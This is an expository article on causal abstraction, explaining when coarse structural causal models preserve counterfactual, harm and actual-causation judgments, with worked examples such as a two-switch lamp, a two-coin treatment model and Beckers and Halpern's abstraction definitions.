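# Do counterfactual, harm and actual-causation judgments survive causal abstraction?

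## What does it take to judge the same event in two causal models?

A causal model is a mathematical description of what affects what in a system, such as which drug lowers blood pressure or which switch lights which lamp. The same system can usually be described well in several ways. A physicist could in principle follow each of the roughly 10²² molecules in a litre of gas, but for most purposes works with temperature and pressure. A political scientist can explain an election voter by voter or by blocs of voters. Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. Much of the formal work goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which requires the two models to agree about the effects of interventions, or changes made to the system from outside.

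Judgments of harm, responsibility and blame depend on what would have happened otherwise in a particular case. People state their values in coarse terms (an injury, a promise, a rescue), but another reasoner, such as an AI, may have to apply those values using a much more detailed model of the same events.

### A lamp with two switches

A hallway lamp has two switches on parallel wires, so either one can light it. Ann uses the first switch and Ben the second. Sometimes the power fails.

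A structural causal model of the hallway needs variables, an equation for each variable that the model explains, and background variables whose values come from outside. Here the explained variables are S₁ and S₂ (the switches, 1 for up and 0 for down) and L (the lamp, 1 for lit and 0 for dark). The background variables are U₁ and U₂, the positions in which Ann and Ben leave their switches, and E, which is 1 when there is electricity. The equations are:

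S₁ = U₁
S₂ = U₂
L = E × max(S₁, S₂)

To get probabilities from the model, we assign probabilities to its background variables. Suppose each switch is up half the time, the power works nine times in ten, and the three are independent. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) write the model as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩, where U is the set of background variables, V the set of explained variables, F the set of equations, and P(U) the probability distribution over the background variables.

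A context is one complete setting of the background variables. Take the context in which Ann leaves her switch up, Ben leaves his down, and the power works. Put those three values into the equations and the rest follows: S₁ = 1, S₂ = 0, L = 1. There is no chance left once the context is in place. (This needs equations that don't run in a circle, and the lamp's don't.)

An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations alone. For example, an intervention that puts Ann's switch down replaces S₁ = U₁ with S₁ = 0. It doesn't matter how the change is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where somebody could set the flame by pouring in kerosene and striking a match, whatever the position of the knob. In the hallway, somebody could connect the bulb to a battery. That makes L = 1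 and leaves both switches where they were, because an intervention on a variable affects its effects but not its causes. For the same reason, "if the lamp had been dark, Ann's switch would have been down" is false on this reading, even on a night when only her switch was keeping the lamp lit.

### Infer, intervene, recompute

To evaluate a counterfactual, we hold the context of the actual case fixed and work out what value a variable would have had under an intervention. Suppose the lamp was lit last night, with Ann's switch up and Ben's down. We can then ask whether the lamp would have been dark if Ann had left her switch down.

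The first step is to infer the context from what happened. The switch positions give U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0, and since the lamp was lit, the power was on. The second step is to intervene, replacing S₁ = U₁ with S₁ = 0. The third is to recompute the lamp's state from the new equations in the old context, which gives L = 1 × max(0, 0) = 0, so the lamp would have been dark. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introduction published on the forum LessWrong, uses the usual names for these steps (abduction, action and prediction). It explains the difficulty with a game of chance, where we can't say how a different move would have gone without knowing whether the die would have landed the same way.

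Often the evidence leaves several contexts open. Suppose a passer-by sees only that Ann's switch is down and the lamp is dark. Three contexts fit: both switches down with the power on (probability 0.225), both down with the power off (0.025), and Ben's switch up with the power off (0.025). If Ann's switch had been up, the lamp would have been lit only in the first context. Given what the passer-by sees, the probability that it would have been lit is therefore 0.225 / 0.275, or about 0.82.

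That probability is lower than the chance that the lamp lights if somebody puts Ann's switch up on an arbitrary night, which is 0.9, the chance that the power works. It is lower because the dark lamp is some evidence of a power cut, and the three-step procedure carries that evidence over into the imagined case. The order of the steps also matters. In a counterfactual, the observation comes from the world where nobody intervened. If somebody instead put the switch up first and then saw a dark lamp, the probability that the lamp is lit would be zero.

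### Three kinds of question

Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, sorts causal questions into three layers. Bareinboim and colleagues call them seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrate them with medical questions: what we can learn about a disease from a symptom, whether aspirin will cure my headache if I take it, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

The lamp example shows the difference between observing and intervening. If I see the lamp lit, the probability that Ann's switch is up rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but if I light the bulb with a battery, that probability stays at 1/2.

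What sets imagining apart from doing is easiest to see with all the contexts laid out.

| Ann's switch | Ben's switch | Power | Probability | Lamp as things are | Lamp with S₁ set to 1 | Lamp with S₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | on | 0.225 | lit | lit | lit |
| up | down | on | 0.225 | lit | lit | dark |
| down | up | on | 0.225 | lit | lit | lit |
| down | down | on | 0.225 | dark | lit | dark |
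| either | either | off | 0.1 | dark | dark | dark |

We answer a question about an intervention by adding up probabilities down a single column. The lamp lights with probability 0.9 when Ann's switch is up and 0.45 when it is down. A question about what would have happened requires comparing several interventions in the same context, so we answer it by reading across a row. Ann's switch decides the outcome in the second and fourth rows, where the lamp would be lit with the switch up and dark with it down. These rows account for 45% of nights.

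The column totals alone don't determine this figure, since they allow anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The higher values would require nights on which raising Ann's switch turns the lamp off, and we know there are no such nights only because we know the wiring. In general, Bareinboim and colleagues define the probability that Y would be y under one intervention and Z would be z under another as the total probability of the contexts in which both hold. A model that can be used to answer questions of this kind can also be used to answer the other two kinds, which involve only a single intervention or none.

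The layers can give very different impressions of the same facts. In a medical example by Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and hurts everybody else, and doctors mostly prescribe it when they see a symptom that only resistant patients show. Among people who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who didn't, so the drug looks beneficial. But if everybody took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did, so it looks harmful. Other probabilities concern what would have happened to particular patients under a different treatment. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. Of those who went without it and survived, roughly nine in ten would have died had they taken it, so the doctors had chosen well. No experiment could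 directly check this judgment about past decisions, because nobody can go back and treat the same patients differently.

All of this requires the context to determine the value of every variable. Pearl assumes that we can always build such a model by adding enough background variables. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that even simple set-ups can involve randomness that no realistic background variable would remove, and develops an account of counterfactuals that also covers these cases. The standard account is enough for the lamp example.

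### The same hallway, described coarsely

A neighbour sees the hallway through a window but doesn't know how many switches there are. The neighbour's model has two explained variables, S for whether somebody has switched the lamp on and L for whether it is lit. Its equations are S = V and L = E × S, where V is a background variable that covers whatever people do to the switches. This is the high-level model, and the one with Ann's and Ben's switches is the low-level model.

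Two functions connect them. The abstraction map, τ, sends each detailed state to a coarse state. For the lamp:

τ(s₁, s₂, l) = (max(s₁, s₂), l)

The coarse variable is "off" when both switches are down and "on" otherwise. The two switches form a cell, a group of detailed variables that make up one coarse variable. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a more realistic example in a study of restaurant meals and body mass. Carbohydrate, fat and protein form a cell that becomes a single variable, calories, calculated as 4C + 9F + 4P. The coarse model omits the restaurant's name.

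The intervention map, ω, sends each permitted detailed intervention to a coarse intervention. Putting both switches down becomes "set S to 0". Putting Ann's switch up becomes "set S to 1", because S is then 1 whatever Ben did.

Putting Ann's switch down and leaving Ben's alone has no counterpart in the neighbour's coarse model. After this intervention, the lamp is switched on with probability 1/2, depending on Ben. In the neighbour's model, S is 1 with probability 0 or 1 if we set it, and with probability 3/4 if we leave it alone. To get a working abstraction, we therefore have to remove this intervention from the permitted list.

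Restricted lists of allowed interventions are normal in this field. Rubenstein and colleagues model a room with two light bulbs and a window, where people can remove the bulbs but can't reach the light switch. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes an election with 99 voters, whom the coarse model lumps into three groups of 33. The campaign's advertisements carry over to the coarse model, but making voter 3 vote yes does not, because it isn't clear which intervention on a group's total would correspond to it.

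Some coarse variables are bad choices. Medical researchers once studied the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease and got contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute this to adding two kinds of cholesterol together. On the consensus they cite, LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL cholesterol protects against it, so two diets that raise the total equally can have opposite effects. Setting total cholesterol to a given level therefore has no definite effect on heart disease unless we specify which kind to change.

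### Judge and translate, or translate and judge

When are the two models in agreement? Beckers and Halpern explain the basic requirement as two routes that should end in the same place. Start with a permitted detailed intervention i. On one route, work out its effects in the detailed model and then translate the results with τ. On the other, translate the intervention with ω and work out its effects in the coarse model. In symbols, with P for the probabilities of outcomes and the letters L and H for the low-level and high-level models:

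τ(P_L under i) = P_H under ω(i), for every permitted i

If we put Ann's switch up, the detailed and coarse routes both imply that the lamp is certainly switched on and is lit with probability 0.9.

This requirement concerns interventions, and it compares probabilities under one intervention at a time. Rubenstein and colleagues listed counterfactual reasoning among the topics they had not discussed. Nine years later, *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) still sets counterfactual quantities aside. Other researchers have studied them, and some definitions of abstraction require the two models to agree in each context, which is a much stronger condition.

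We can use the same two routes to test moral and causal judgments by comparing verdicts instead of probabilities. We start with a particular case and a question about it, such as whether the event would have happened anyway, who caused it, whether it harmed someone, or whether someone is to blame. We can judge the case in the detailed model and then translate the verdict into coarse terms, or translate the case and the question first and then judge in the coarse model. A kind of judgment survives abstraction if the two verdicts always match.

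On Tuesday both hallway switches are up, and on Wednesday only Ann's is. On both nights the power works, the lamp burns until morning, and somebody has to pay for the electricity. The first question is whether the lamp would have been dark if nobody had switched it on. In the detailed model, putting both switches down makes the lamp dark on both nights. Setting S to 0 in the neighbour's model has the same result, so the verdicts match.

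The next question is whether the lamp would have been dark if Ann had left her switch down. In the detailed model the answer is no for Tuesday, because of Ben, and yes for Wednesday. The neighbour's coarse model has no intervention that corresponds to Ann leaving her switch down. Both nights also have the same coarse description, with the lamp switched on, the power working and the light burning, so any rule for deriving a verdict about Ann from the coarse model must give the same answer for both and be wrong on one of them.

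## Why can two models agree on every intervention and disagree about what would have happened?

The neighbour's model is wrong about Ann because it leaves her out. But even two models with the same variables and the same probabilities under every intervention can disagree about whether a particular patient would have lived without a treatment. If a definition of abstraction compares models only under interventions, each of these models counts as a faithful summary of the other.

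### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model an exact transformation of a detailed one when, for every permitted intervention on the detailed model, pushing the resulting distribution through τ gives the coarse model's distribution under the intervention that ω assigns. Pushing a distribution through τ means adding up the probabilities of all the detailed states that share a coarse description.

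The map ω also has to meet two conditions. First, every permitted coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that it can be carried out. Second, ω must preserve order, which means that if one detailed intervention does everything another does and possibly more, the same must hold for their coarse counterparts. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of two quantities that always cancel out, so that their sum is zero even without an intervention. Without the second condition, ω could match "do nothing" in the detailed model with "set the sum to zero" in the coarse one, because the probabilities agree.

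The neighbour's model of the hallway satisfies the definition as long as we keep to the restricted list of interventions. But the definition doesn't constrain counterfactuals, which Rubenstein and colleagues did not discuss.

### Two coins

Suppose a doctor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to treat each patient. X is 1 if the patient gets the treatment, and Y is 1 if the patient dies. Half of all patients have a hidden trait, U, which has nothing to do with the doctor's coin. Here are two models of what happens next:

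Model A: Y = U
Model B: Y = X xor U

"Xor" means that Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In model A, the trait is fatal and the treatment does nothing. In model B, the treatment kills patients who lack the trait and saves those who have it.

| Treated? | Trait? | Probability | A: what happens | A: if untreated | A: if treated | B: what happens | B: if untreated | B: if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
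| no | no | 1/4 | lives | lives | lives | lives | lives | dies |
| no | yes | 1/4 | dies | dies | dies | dies | dies | lives |
| yes | no | 1/4 | lives | lives | lives | dies | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | 1/4 | dies | dies | dies | lives | dies | lives |

Without intervention, a quarter of patients in both models are treated and die, a quarter are treated and live, and the untreated split the same way. Half of the patients die in both models if the doctor treats everybody, and half die if the doctor treats nobody. Intervening on Y, say by rescuing every patient in some other way, leaves X a fair coin flip in both models. Setting both X and Y leaves no randomness in either variable. There are no other interventions, so we can take τ and ω to be identity maps, and each model is an exact transformation of the other.

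The share of people who would die if treated and live if untreated is 0 in model A and 1/2 in model B. This difference doesn't show up in the death rates because, in model B, the treatment would save the other half.

Suppose a patient was treated and died. According to model A, she would have died without the treatment too, but according to model B, she would have lived. Bareinboim and colleagues, who use a version of this example adapted from Pearl, point out that this difference matters for deciding who or what is to blame for the death. In terms of the two routes from the previous section, translating the case between the models changes nothing, yet the verdicts are opposite. So but-for judgments don't always survive exact transformation.

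The same thing can happen in a betting game, which *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also takes from Pearl. A player guesses how a fair coin will land. Under one rule, the player wins if the guess is right, and under the other, the player wins if the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Every strategy wins half the time under both rules. But in any given round, a different guess would have changed the result under the first rule but not under the second.

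Models A and B describe different worlds, although some people, including the statistician Philip Dawid, doubt that questions about what would have happened are meaningful. If a blood test could detect the trait, doctors could treat only patients who lack it, and those patients would all live in model A and all die in model B. The two models agree about every intervention only as long as the trait cannot be observed.

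### What an experiment leaves open

An experiment can show how many people die with the treatment and how many die without it, but not whether the same people would die in both cases. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) puts this in terms of probability theory, where interventions give a family of marginal distributions and counterfactuals require the joint distribution over them.

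In the two-coin example, we can write out everything the experiment does not determine. Let p be the share of people who would die if treated and live if untreated.

| | Would live if untreated | Would die if untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would die if treated | p | 1/2 − p | 1/2 |
| Would live if treated | 1/2 − p | p | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The experiment fixes the totals, but p can be anything from 0 (model A) to 1/2 (model B). *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses a construction that amounts to moving along this range. In model A, everybody either lives or dies regardless of treatment. Suppose we take a small share ε of the population from each group, and those from one group now die only if treated, while those from the other die only if untreated. The death rates stay the same and p rises from 0 to ε.

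This freedom extends beyond fair coins. With a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, there are four types of patient: those who live regardless, those who die regardless, those the treatment kills and those it saves. The four shares add up to 1, and an experiment gives two more equations, so one number usually remains free. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) calls this number λ and describes the resulting models, which agree about all observations and interventions but not about counterfactuals.

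*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) describes another version, with n treatments and n outcomes. In one model, each patient has a fixed outcome that no treatment can change. In the other, each patient's treatments are randomly matched one to one with outcomes, so no two treatments lead to the same outcome for that patient. In both models, each treatment leads to each outcome with probability 1/n.

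### Bounds on the answer

Experiments do narrow things down. Write d₁ for the death rate if everybody is treated and d₀ for the death rate if nobody is. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give these bounds on the share p:

max(0, d₁ − d₀) ≤ p ≤ min(d₁, 1 − d₀)

The upper bound holds because everyone the treatment would kill is both among those who would die if treated and among those who would live if untreated, so they can't outnumber either group. For the lower bound, if the treatment raises the death rate by ten percentage points, it must kill at least a tenth of the population, and more if it also saves some people. Tian and Pearl prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can tighten them without further assumptions.

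In the two-coin example, both death rates are 1/2, so the bounds are 0 and 1/2, and Models A and B each reach one of them. For Ann's switch, where the outcome is a lit lamp instead of death, the same formula gives the range of 0.45 to 0.55 mentioned earlier.

Records of what people chose for themselves can narrow the range further, though they don't help in the two-coin example. There, a quarter of the population was treated and died, and a quarter was treated and would have lived untreated. These two groups could be the same people or have no members in common, so the probability that a treated patient who died would have lived untreated could be anything from 0 to 1.

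The records help a great deal in the earlier example, where doctors mostly gave the drug to resistant patients. If everybody took the drug, 25% of the population would survive. Since 21.5% of the population took it and survived, only 3.5% went without it and would have survived with it. Another 48.3% went without it and died, so the drug could have saved at most 7% of that group. (In the full model, the figure is about 2%.) Interventional and observational data together can therefore come close to settling a question about what would have happened.

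If an exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by R, and nothing else affects both the exposure and the disease, then the probability that an exposed person who fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure is at least 1 − 1/R. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required R to be greater than 2, which guarantees that the exposure more likely than not made the difference. They call this rule conservative because the true probability may be higher. In the two-coin example R is 1, so the lower bound is zero and gives no information.

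A further assumption can determine p exactly. If we know that the treatment never saves anybody, then p is d₁ − d₀, which is 0 in the two-coin example, so model A is right. In the hallway, our knowledge of the wiring plays this role. The data can sometimes refute such an assumption, but not always. Model B violates the no-saving assumption for half of all patients and still passes Tian and Pearl's test.

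### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The models in the two-coin example agree on every intervention only because exactly half the patients have the trait. If 70% had it, treating everybody would kill 70% of patients in model A and 30% in model B, and a trial could tell the models apart. Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformations exclude the pair for this reason, since they have to work for every choice of background probabilities. But the problem also arises without this coincidence. Suppose a trial finds that 70% of patients die with the treatment and 70% die without it. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the share who would die only if treated could still be anything from 0% to 30%.

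Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, about the three layers of seeing, doing and imagining. In their terms, the third layer collapses to the second for a given model if every model that agrees with it about all interventions also agrees with it about all counterfactuals. They show that the layers almost never collapse, so facts about observations almost never settle all questions about interventions, and facts about interventions almost never settle all questions about counterfactuals.

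"Almost never" here means with probability zero, although models with a collapse do exist. Bareinboim and colleagues group together models that agree about all counterfactuals and treat each group as a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. The points where a collapse happens have total volume zero, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. If we picked a model at random, using any smooth probability distribution over this space, the chance of picking one with a collapse would therefore be zero.

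With one treatment and one outcome, we can plot the death rates d₀ and d₁ as a point in a square. The exceptions are the points on the edge, where one of the rates is exactly 0 or 1, because only there do the two bounds on p meet. Everywhere inside the square, p has a range of possible values.

The models people use are not picked at random, and many of them lie on an edge. Because the lamp is never lit when both switches are down, interventions alone determine how often it makes a difference whether anybody has switched the lamp on, which is 0.9 of the time whatever the wiring. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a variable that copies a coin toss, and Ibeling and Icard note that the layers collapse in any model that has no randomness. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the disagreement is. In the drug example, it was a few percentage points.

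Bareinboim and colleagues prove that interventions don't determine counterfactuals, using a method much like the move from model A towards model B. They take two contexts in which some variable would respond differently to an intervention, and swap the two responses with a small probability. The probabilities under each intervention stay the same, but the swap changes which responses occur together within a context.

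Ibeling and Icard prove that experiments can't, in general, show that we are dealing with one of the exceptions. Even someone who could run every possible experiment, over and over, could not verify an assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experimental results. Any such assumption has to come from another source, such as knowledge of the system's wiring.

The number of counterfactual questions that interventions leave open also grows with the size of the model. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) builds models from pairs of variables, using the same xor trick, and each pair adds one yes-or-no fact that no intervention reveals. With 40 variables, or 20 pairs, about a million models agree about every intervention but differ about counterfactuals. In another of Emadi's constructions, the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables.

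### The same theorem for coarse models

Xia and Bareinboim extend the theorem to abstraction. They compare a detailed and a coarse model layer by layer, counting only the detailed questions that have a coarse counterpart. They show that a coarse model that matches the detailed one on a lower layer will almost never match it on a higher one. The exceptions again form a set of volume zero.

In one of their examples, a coarse model matches every observed frequency but gets the effect of an intervention wrong. Patients can take two doses of a cancer drug, and the coarse model records only whether they took both. The drug works only for wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. About 85% of patients who take both doses recover, and the coarse model reproduces this figure. But it also implies that 85% would recover if everybody took both doses, when the true figure is 50%.

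We can adapt the two-coin example to show the same failure under abstraction. Let the hidden trait be a gene, G, that the detailed model includes as an explained variable, with Y = X xor G. Let τ drop the gene, and suppose that nobody can alter genes, so the permitted interventions concern only X and Y. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping a variable nobody intervenes on, and treating it as background noise, is an exact transformation. In this case it gives model B, which is the right answer. But model A is also an exact transformation of the detailed model. Somebody who has only the experimental results can't tell which model to use, and if they choose A, they will wrongly conclude that a treated patient without the gene would have died even without treatment.

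Xia and Bareinboim conclude that we need causal assumptions from outside the data, and they propose using a causal diagram, which shows which variables directly affect which others and where there may be hidden common causes. A diagram can rule out some models that fit every experiment. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, imagine a casino that predicts which of three slot machines each customer will choose, then gives that machine an average payout, one of the others a better payout and the third a worse one. Customers win 40% of the time on each machine, whether they choose it or are randomly assigned to it. An honest casino where every machine pays out 40% of the time would produce the same win rates. But in the rigged casino, customers who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. A diagram in which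 the choice of machine affects winning, and nothing hidden affects both, rules out the rigged casino.

The same kind of diagram isn't enough to identify the right model in the two-coin example. If we know that the treatment affects survival and that nothing hidden affects both, we can exclude model A, where the treatment does nothing. But every value of p above 0 fits this diagram, so the treatment might kill half of all patients or one in a thousand.

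## Which definitions of abstraction preserve counterfactuals?

Beckers and Halpern show that two models with nothing in common can each be an exact transformation of the other. For example, one model could describe the hallway on a night when we know that both switches are up and the power is on, and the other could describe the tides in a harbour at an hour when we know that the water is high. If the only permitted intervention in either model is to do nothing, and τ maps every state of the hallway to "high water", then applying τ to the hallway model's outcome gives high water with probability 1, as does running the tide model directly. The tide model is therefore an exact transformation of the hallway model. The same construction works in the other direction.

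An exact transformation constrains the coarse model only in situations that have nonzero probability under a permitted intervention. If the distribution is chosen conveniently and few interventions are permitted, almost no situations need to be checked. Beckers and Halpern therefore propose four stricter definitions: uniform transformation, τ-abstraction, strong τ-abstraction and constructive τ-abstraction.

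### Agreement for every distribution

A coarse model is a uniform transformation of a detailed one, under fixed maps τ and ω, if for every probability distribution P_L over the detailed contexts there is a distribution P_H over the coarse contexts that makes the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one. This definition compares the equations of the two models, so a particular choice of probabilities can no longer hide a difference between them.

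Beckers and Halpern say that this excludes the unrelated models, but as they set up the example, it doesn't. Because τ sends every hallway state to high water, a tide model that is certain of high water matches any distribution we choose for the hallway. It takes a later condition on τ to exclude that pair. The new definition does achieve something more important, which they prove as a theorem. A coarse model is a uniform transformation of a detailed one exactly when there is a function τ_U from detailed contexts to coarse contexts such that

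τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)), for every detailed context u and every permitted intervention i

Here M_L(u, i) is the state of the detailed model in context u under intervention i, and M_H is defined likewise for the coarse model. The context map τ_U takes each context of the detailed model to a context of the coarse one. With a context map, intervening on the detailed model and then abstracting gives the same state, in each context, as abstracting first and then intervening on the coarse model, whereas an exact transformation only requires the overall probabilities to match.

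For one half of the proof, we take a context map and set the probability of each coarse context to the total probability of the detailed contexts that map to it. The two models then agree under every permitted intervention, whatever P_L is.

For the other half, suppose we have a uniform transformation. It has to work for every P_L, including one that gives probability 1 to a single context u. With that P_L, each permitted intervention i leads to one coarse state, and P_H must give that state probability 1 under ω(i). So for each i, the coarse contexts that produce the wrong state have total probability zero. If there are countably many permitted interventions, the coarse contexts that produce the wrong state for at least one of them also have total probability zero. Some coarse context therefore produces the right state for all of them, and we can choose it as τ_U(u).

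The proof requires that the interventions can be numbered, although the theorem's statement omits this condition. Suppose that in one model a dial has a continuous range of settings, all of them harmless. In a second model, one setting is fatal, and it is drawn uniformly at random from the range. Any given setting is harmless with probability 1 in both models. But every context of the second model contains a fatal setting, so none matches the harmless dial.

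The theorem implies that neither model in the two-coin pair is a uniform transformation of the other. A context map from model A to model B would have to send a patient who dies with or without treatment to a patient in B who does the same, and B has no such patients. A map from B to A would need a patient in A whom the treatment kills, and A has none.

### One coarse context for all interventions

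A context map preserves the answers to counterfactual questions because it chooses one coarse context for u and uses it for every intervention.

To see this, take two permitted interventions, i and j, and two coarse outcomes, a and b. In the detailed model, the probability that a would happen under i and b under j is the total probability of the contexts u in which

τ(M_L(u, i)) = a and τ(M_L(u, j)) = b

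By the theorem, these are exactly the contexts in which

M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) = a and M_H(τ_U(u), ω(j)) = b

If P_H is the distribution that the context map induces, this total is also the coarse model's probability of a under ω(i) and b under ω(j). The argument works for any number of interventions. If doing nothing is one of them, the argument also covers evidence about what actually happened, so we can infer, intervene and recompute in the coarse model and get the right answer.

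In the hallway, let the permitted interventions be doing nothing, putting both switches down and putting Ann's switch up. The context map sends (u₁, u₂, e) to (max(u₁, u₂), e), which reduces eight detailed contexts to four coarse ones:

| Has anybody switched the lamp on? | Power | Probability | Lamp as things are | Lamp with S set to 1 | Lamp with S set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.675 | lit | lit | dark |
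| no | on | 0.225 | dark | lit | dark |
| yes | off | 0.075 | dark | dark | dark |
| no | off | 0.025 | dark | dark | dark |

Suppose we know only that the lamp is dark, and we want the probability that it would have been lit if Ann's switch had been up. In the detailed model, the lamp is dark on 32.5% of nights. On 22.5% of nights it is dark because both switches are down while the power works, so the probability is 0.225 / 0.325, or about 0.69. In the neighbour's model, only one row has a dark lamp that would light if S were set to 1, and the probability is the same.

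The guarantee covers only permitted interventions. Putting Ann's switch down is not one of them, so the context map does not help determine the verdict about Ann. If only one intervention were permitted, the map would not guarantee any comparison between interventions.

Context maps can be chained, and Beckers and Halpern prove that applying one uniform transformation after another gives a uniform transformation. So if counterfactuals carry over from voters to blocs and from blocs to the national result, they carry over from voters to the national result.

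Some recent work includes this requirement in the definition of abstraction. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) calls it "pointwise counterfactual consistency", meaning that the two models must coincide for every setting of the background variables. Other work, such as *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), still uses the weaker requirement of interventional consistency. So if we know only that one model abstracts another, we can't tell whether we can use the abstract model for counterfactuals.

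### Right equations, wrong probabilities

In a uniform transformation, a suitable P_H always exists, but someone using the coarse model may have chosen an unsuitable one. Comparing the models under interventions won't always reveal the mistake.

Suppose model B is correct and 70% of patients have the hidden trait. Let model C have one context for each of the four patient types from the previous section. C is a uniform transformation of B, because we can map every patient with the trait to "saved by the treatment" and every other patient to "killed by the treatment". The induced distribution over C's contexts is 70% saved and 30% killed.

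C could instead have a distribution in which the treatment saves 40% of people, 30% die regardless and 30% live regardless. The death rate is still 30% if everybody gets the treatment and 70% if nobody does, so C still matches B under every intervention. But in C, the treatment never kills anybody.

In this example the variables, the equations and both maps are correct, but the verdicts about individual patients are still wrong. To get them right, C must use the distribution that the context map induces, or another with the same counterfactual probabilities. The neighbour in the hallway example can't make this mistake, because the probabilities under the permitted interventions determine the probability of each row in the table above.

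### When the translation changes the question

With a context map, the low-level and high-level models' answers to a counterfactual question agree once ω has translated the question. But the translation may change the question's meaning, as one of Beckers and Halpern's examples shows.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both invited to a party. In one model, Ben goes if and only if Ann goes. In the other, each decides independently. In the first model, we can only intervene to make Ann go or make her stay at home. In the second, we can only intervene to make both go or make both stay at home. If τ leaves every state as it is, and ω matches "Ann stays at home" with "both stay at home", each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

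In the first model, Ben would have stayed at home if Ann had. The translated claim is that Ben would have stayed at home if both of them had, which is true in the second model even though Ann has no influence on Ben there.

To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive the intervention map from τ. They apply τ to every detailed state in which the intervened variables have their new values. If the results are exactly the coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, with the rest free to vary, then the matching intervention sets those coarse variables to those values. Otherwise there is no match. In the party example, τ changes nothing, so "Ann stays at home" can match only itself.

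They also found that a uniform transformation can have more detail than the model it is supposed to summarise. We could add a master switch to the neighbour's model, keeping the old equations for when it is on and choosing any equations we like for when it is off. The map τ would add "master switch on" to the description of every night. The result would still be a uniform transformation of the hallway, because no detailed context corresponds to the master switch being off. But the model would now contain equations for what would happen with the switch off, and nothing in the hallway supports them.

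Beckers and Halpern fix this by requiring τ to be surjective, so every coarse state must be the translation of at least one detailed state. This also rules out the tides, since no state of the hallway translates into low water.

A τ-abstraction combines these conditions. Both τ and the context map must be surjective, and the intervention map must be the one that τ determines. We can still choose which detailed interventions to permit, and we need that choice in the hallway. Putting Ann's switch down leaves every coarse state possible, so τ matches it with "do nothing", even though it sometimes turns off the lamp. We therefore have to exclude it, as before.

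### Strong and constructive abstraction

In a strong τ-abstraction, we can't choose which interventions to allow. Every detailed intervention that matches a coarse one must be allowed, and every possible intervention on the coarse variables must match a detailed one. Any counterfactual question we can state in coarse terms then corresponds to at least one detailed question, and all the corresponding detailed questions have the same answer.

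Beckers and Halpern illustrate how demanding this is with an object in the earth's gravitational field. The detailed variables are its mass m, speed v and height h, and the coarse variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting the mass still allows any pair of energies, because the speed and height can vary, so the matching intervention on the energies is to do nothing. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies, so the energy model is not a strong τ-abstraction. It is still a τ-abstraction if the only interventions we permit on the detailed variables are doing nothing and setting all three together.

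The energy model has a related problem with counterfactuals. Suppose we ask what the potential energy would have been if the kinetic energy had been twice as large. It would have stayed the same if the object had moved faster, but doubled if the object had been twice as heavy. The coarse description doesn't distinguish these two cases.

Coarse variables sometimes can't be changed independently. Beckers and Halpern describe a picture of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, with one coarse variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. We can't make the upper half completely black and keep the left half white, because the two halves share a quarter of the picture. A question about changing only one count may therefore have no meaning, though we can still make a τ-abstraction by setting both counts together.

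A constructive τ-abstraction is a strong τ-abstraction in which each coarse variable is calculated from its own group of detailed variables. The groups don't overlap, and we put any detailed variables we want to ignore into a separate group. In the election example, each bloc's total depends only on the votes of its own 33 members. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice.

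The definition is stricter than it looks, because the list still includes every detailed intervention that has a match. Putting Ann's switch down is one of them, and its match is to do nothing, so the neighbour's model fails. Averages of real numbers fail too, because fixing one of the numbers leaves the average free to take any value, and the match is again to do nothing. Beckers and Halpern still count a model of averages among their constructive abstractions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, avoid this problem by considering only interventions on whole cells. By their definition, the neighbour's model is a constructive abstraction of the hallway, because any way of setting both switches determines whether S is 1 or 0.

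Beckers and Halpern conjecture that strong τ-abstractions are always constructive, perhaps under minor technical conditions. Englberger and Dhami disagree (*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, 2025). They consider coarse variables that correspond to slanted directions in a plane, such as the sum and difference of two detailed numbers. Each coarse variable depends on both numbers, so the numbers can't be divided into separate cells, one for each coarse variable. They note that concepts in neural networks may be spread across many neurons in this way.

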